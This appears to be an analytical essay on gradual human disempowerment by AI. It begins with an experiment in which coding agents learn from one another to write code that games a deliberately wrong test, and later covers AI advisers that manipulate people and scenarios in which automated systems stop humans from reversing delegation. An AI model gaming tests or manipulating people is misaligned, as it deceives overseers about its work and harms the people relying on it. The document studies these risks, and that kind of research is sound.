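An experiment from November 2026 found that AI agents can learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming problems to about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem included a test with a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to trick the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the test's wrong answer.

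Agents rarely cheated on their own, but most did after seeing a teammate get away with it. These figures come from several of the 17 experiments, so comparisons between them are rough:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
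| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

This is good evidence that a group of agents can behave worse than its members do alone. But the rule about what counted as success also caused much of the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. The choice of model mattered too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat being accepted. The cheating also did not always last, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated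 when the networks moved on to a second problem.

The benefits office could have a similar problem if its tools learned from a shared record of closed claims. One tool might meet its deadline by guessing why a claimant had left their job. If the office counted the claim as finished, other tools might start guessing too. This is only an analogy, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems and the first cheat was usually planted.

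The agents had no way to correct the faulty test, but a person could have done so in a minute. An office with someone competent to redesign its work would find out why its tools were guessing and change the form or the deadline. The experiment shows how an institution might start to drift, but it does not show whether people would lose the power to stop it.

The experiments suggest that early corrections work better. When the record did not say whether a cheat had been accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Somebody with authority over the whole system would have to make that change.

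### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens now are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

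Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over its companies and public debate. A single worldwide slide into powerlessness therefore seems unlikely to him. If enough voters and governments act on their fear of advanced AI, they could change its course before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

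Jedlička slightly overstates how one-sided the scenarios are. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether institutions could keep each other in check and explain why they expect this to fail. But he is right that they say little about unions, parties or protest movements. They mainly discuss revolution, which they think AI surveillance and policing could prevent.

A better reply is that many forms of resistance work by withholding labour. The screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts. If a studio could make films without writers, a strike would cost it nothing. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while institutions still need people, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. The machine-breakers' direct effect was also often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges.

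Christiano expects that some countries would resist the change by slowing down, and would then fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he added that once people had delegated enough work to AI, the resulting system would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. In the earlier example, suppose people correct only a twentieth of the gap each year until it passes 20 points, and then correct half of it. Starting from zero, the gap grows for 14 years and then falls from about 20 to 12 in one year. This is much better than endless drift, but it depends on people still being able to make the large correction after 14 years of small ones.

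Crises might help in the same way, because leaders often accept changes in an emergency that they would otherwise refuse. But in an emergency, leaders can get authority and money much faster than they can learn how their institutions work. In 2020 Congress was willing to spend enormous sums on the unemployed, but the states couldn't reprogram their systems in time to pay each person the right amount. Christiano thinks an unrecoverable failure would also be most likely during a crisis, since many automated systems would face unfamiliar conditions at once. Whether people regain control in a crisis or lose it probably depends on how well they understand their institutions when it begins.

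### Can competition or AI advisers protect people?

Competition often replaces institutions that can't reform themselves. Factories built around electric motors eventually displaced those built around steam engines, and badly automated companies or even states might be displaced in a similar way.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition used to protect people because successful institutions needed them. A state or an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran short of them and lost to its rivals. If AI does the work, competition would still remove institutions that fell behind, but an institution could get ahead without serving people, and harming them may no longer be a disadvantage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this "a great point" about culture.

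One counterargument is that an AI-run company that does what its owners ask could compete as hard as any other and then pay them the profits. In a very rich economy, feeding and housing everybody might cost so little that a company or country that did so would remain almost as competitive. This is a strong reply to the fear of absolute disempowerment, but it is less convincing about relative disempowerment, because waiting for people to make decisions could be a much greater competitive disadvantage than keeping them comfortable. In Critch's story, companies that leave decisions to people fall behind, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose their influence.

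The same pressure limits the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more reason they have to get round it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they believe people can still intervene.

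AI could also help people defend their interests. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer could get a good AI lawyer for almost nothing, and a legislature with few staff could have AI check every contract the benefits office signs. Voters could ask AI which proposed laws would weaken their influence in 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

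AI advisers carry their own risks. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how an AI could erode a person's power just by giving advice. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the joint work systematically departed from human values. Using advisers from more than one supplier would reduce these risks, provided the advisers didn't share faults.

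Even perfect advice would do more to fix people's lack of knowledge than their lack of power. A claimant might learn which rule is unfair and how to change it, but still need a vote or a strike that the government has reason to care about. Advice could do the most good soon, by helping people organise while they still have that kind of power. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes leaving the problem to future AI as a common way of avoiding the argument. That criticism seems fair when the plan is to wait, but less fair when people use today's AI to protect their influence.

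### Can anyone measure lost influence?

Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, is very uncertain how likely any of the scenarios are. Better measurements could narrow the disagreement and might give some warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cautions that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

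Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also count the major company decisions AI makes and measure how much money it spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking how complicated laws have become, because people can't easily influence rules they don't understand.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index for culture that is a weighted average of four scores. They measure how much popular content people make, how far people choose what others see, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. With equal weights, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 would give an index of 0.65. If the second score fell to 0.1 and the others each rose by 0.1, the index would still be 0.65, even though AI would now choose nearly everything people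 see. Sahoo's plan guards against this by requiring a review whenever any one score falls too far within a year.

A measure of power also has to distinguish control from luck. Someone who receives a generous benefit whatever they do is well off but has no control over it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* lists this distinction as one of four requirements. The others are that the measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, that its zero and one should have clear meanings, and that it should be usable for tracking losses of power. The paper finds that an earlier measure, based on how well a person could expect to do across many possible goals, fails to distinguish control from luck and depends on such assumptions.

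These proposals mostly describe how much influence people have now, but it matters more whether people could regain influence they had lost. A legislature could test part of this each year by picking 20 automated decisions at random, ordering a small, harmless change to each, and counting how many changes agencies made within a month and proved to an outside inspector. If the number fell from 19 to 12 over a few years, lawmakers would learn that they were losing control well before they had to give an important order. The test would show only whether the government could still change its systems, so somebody would also have to check whether it still changed course when voters wanted it to.
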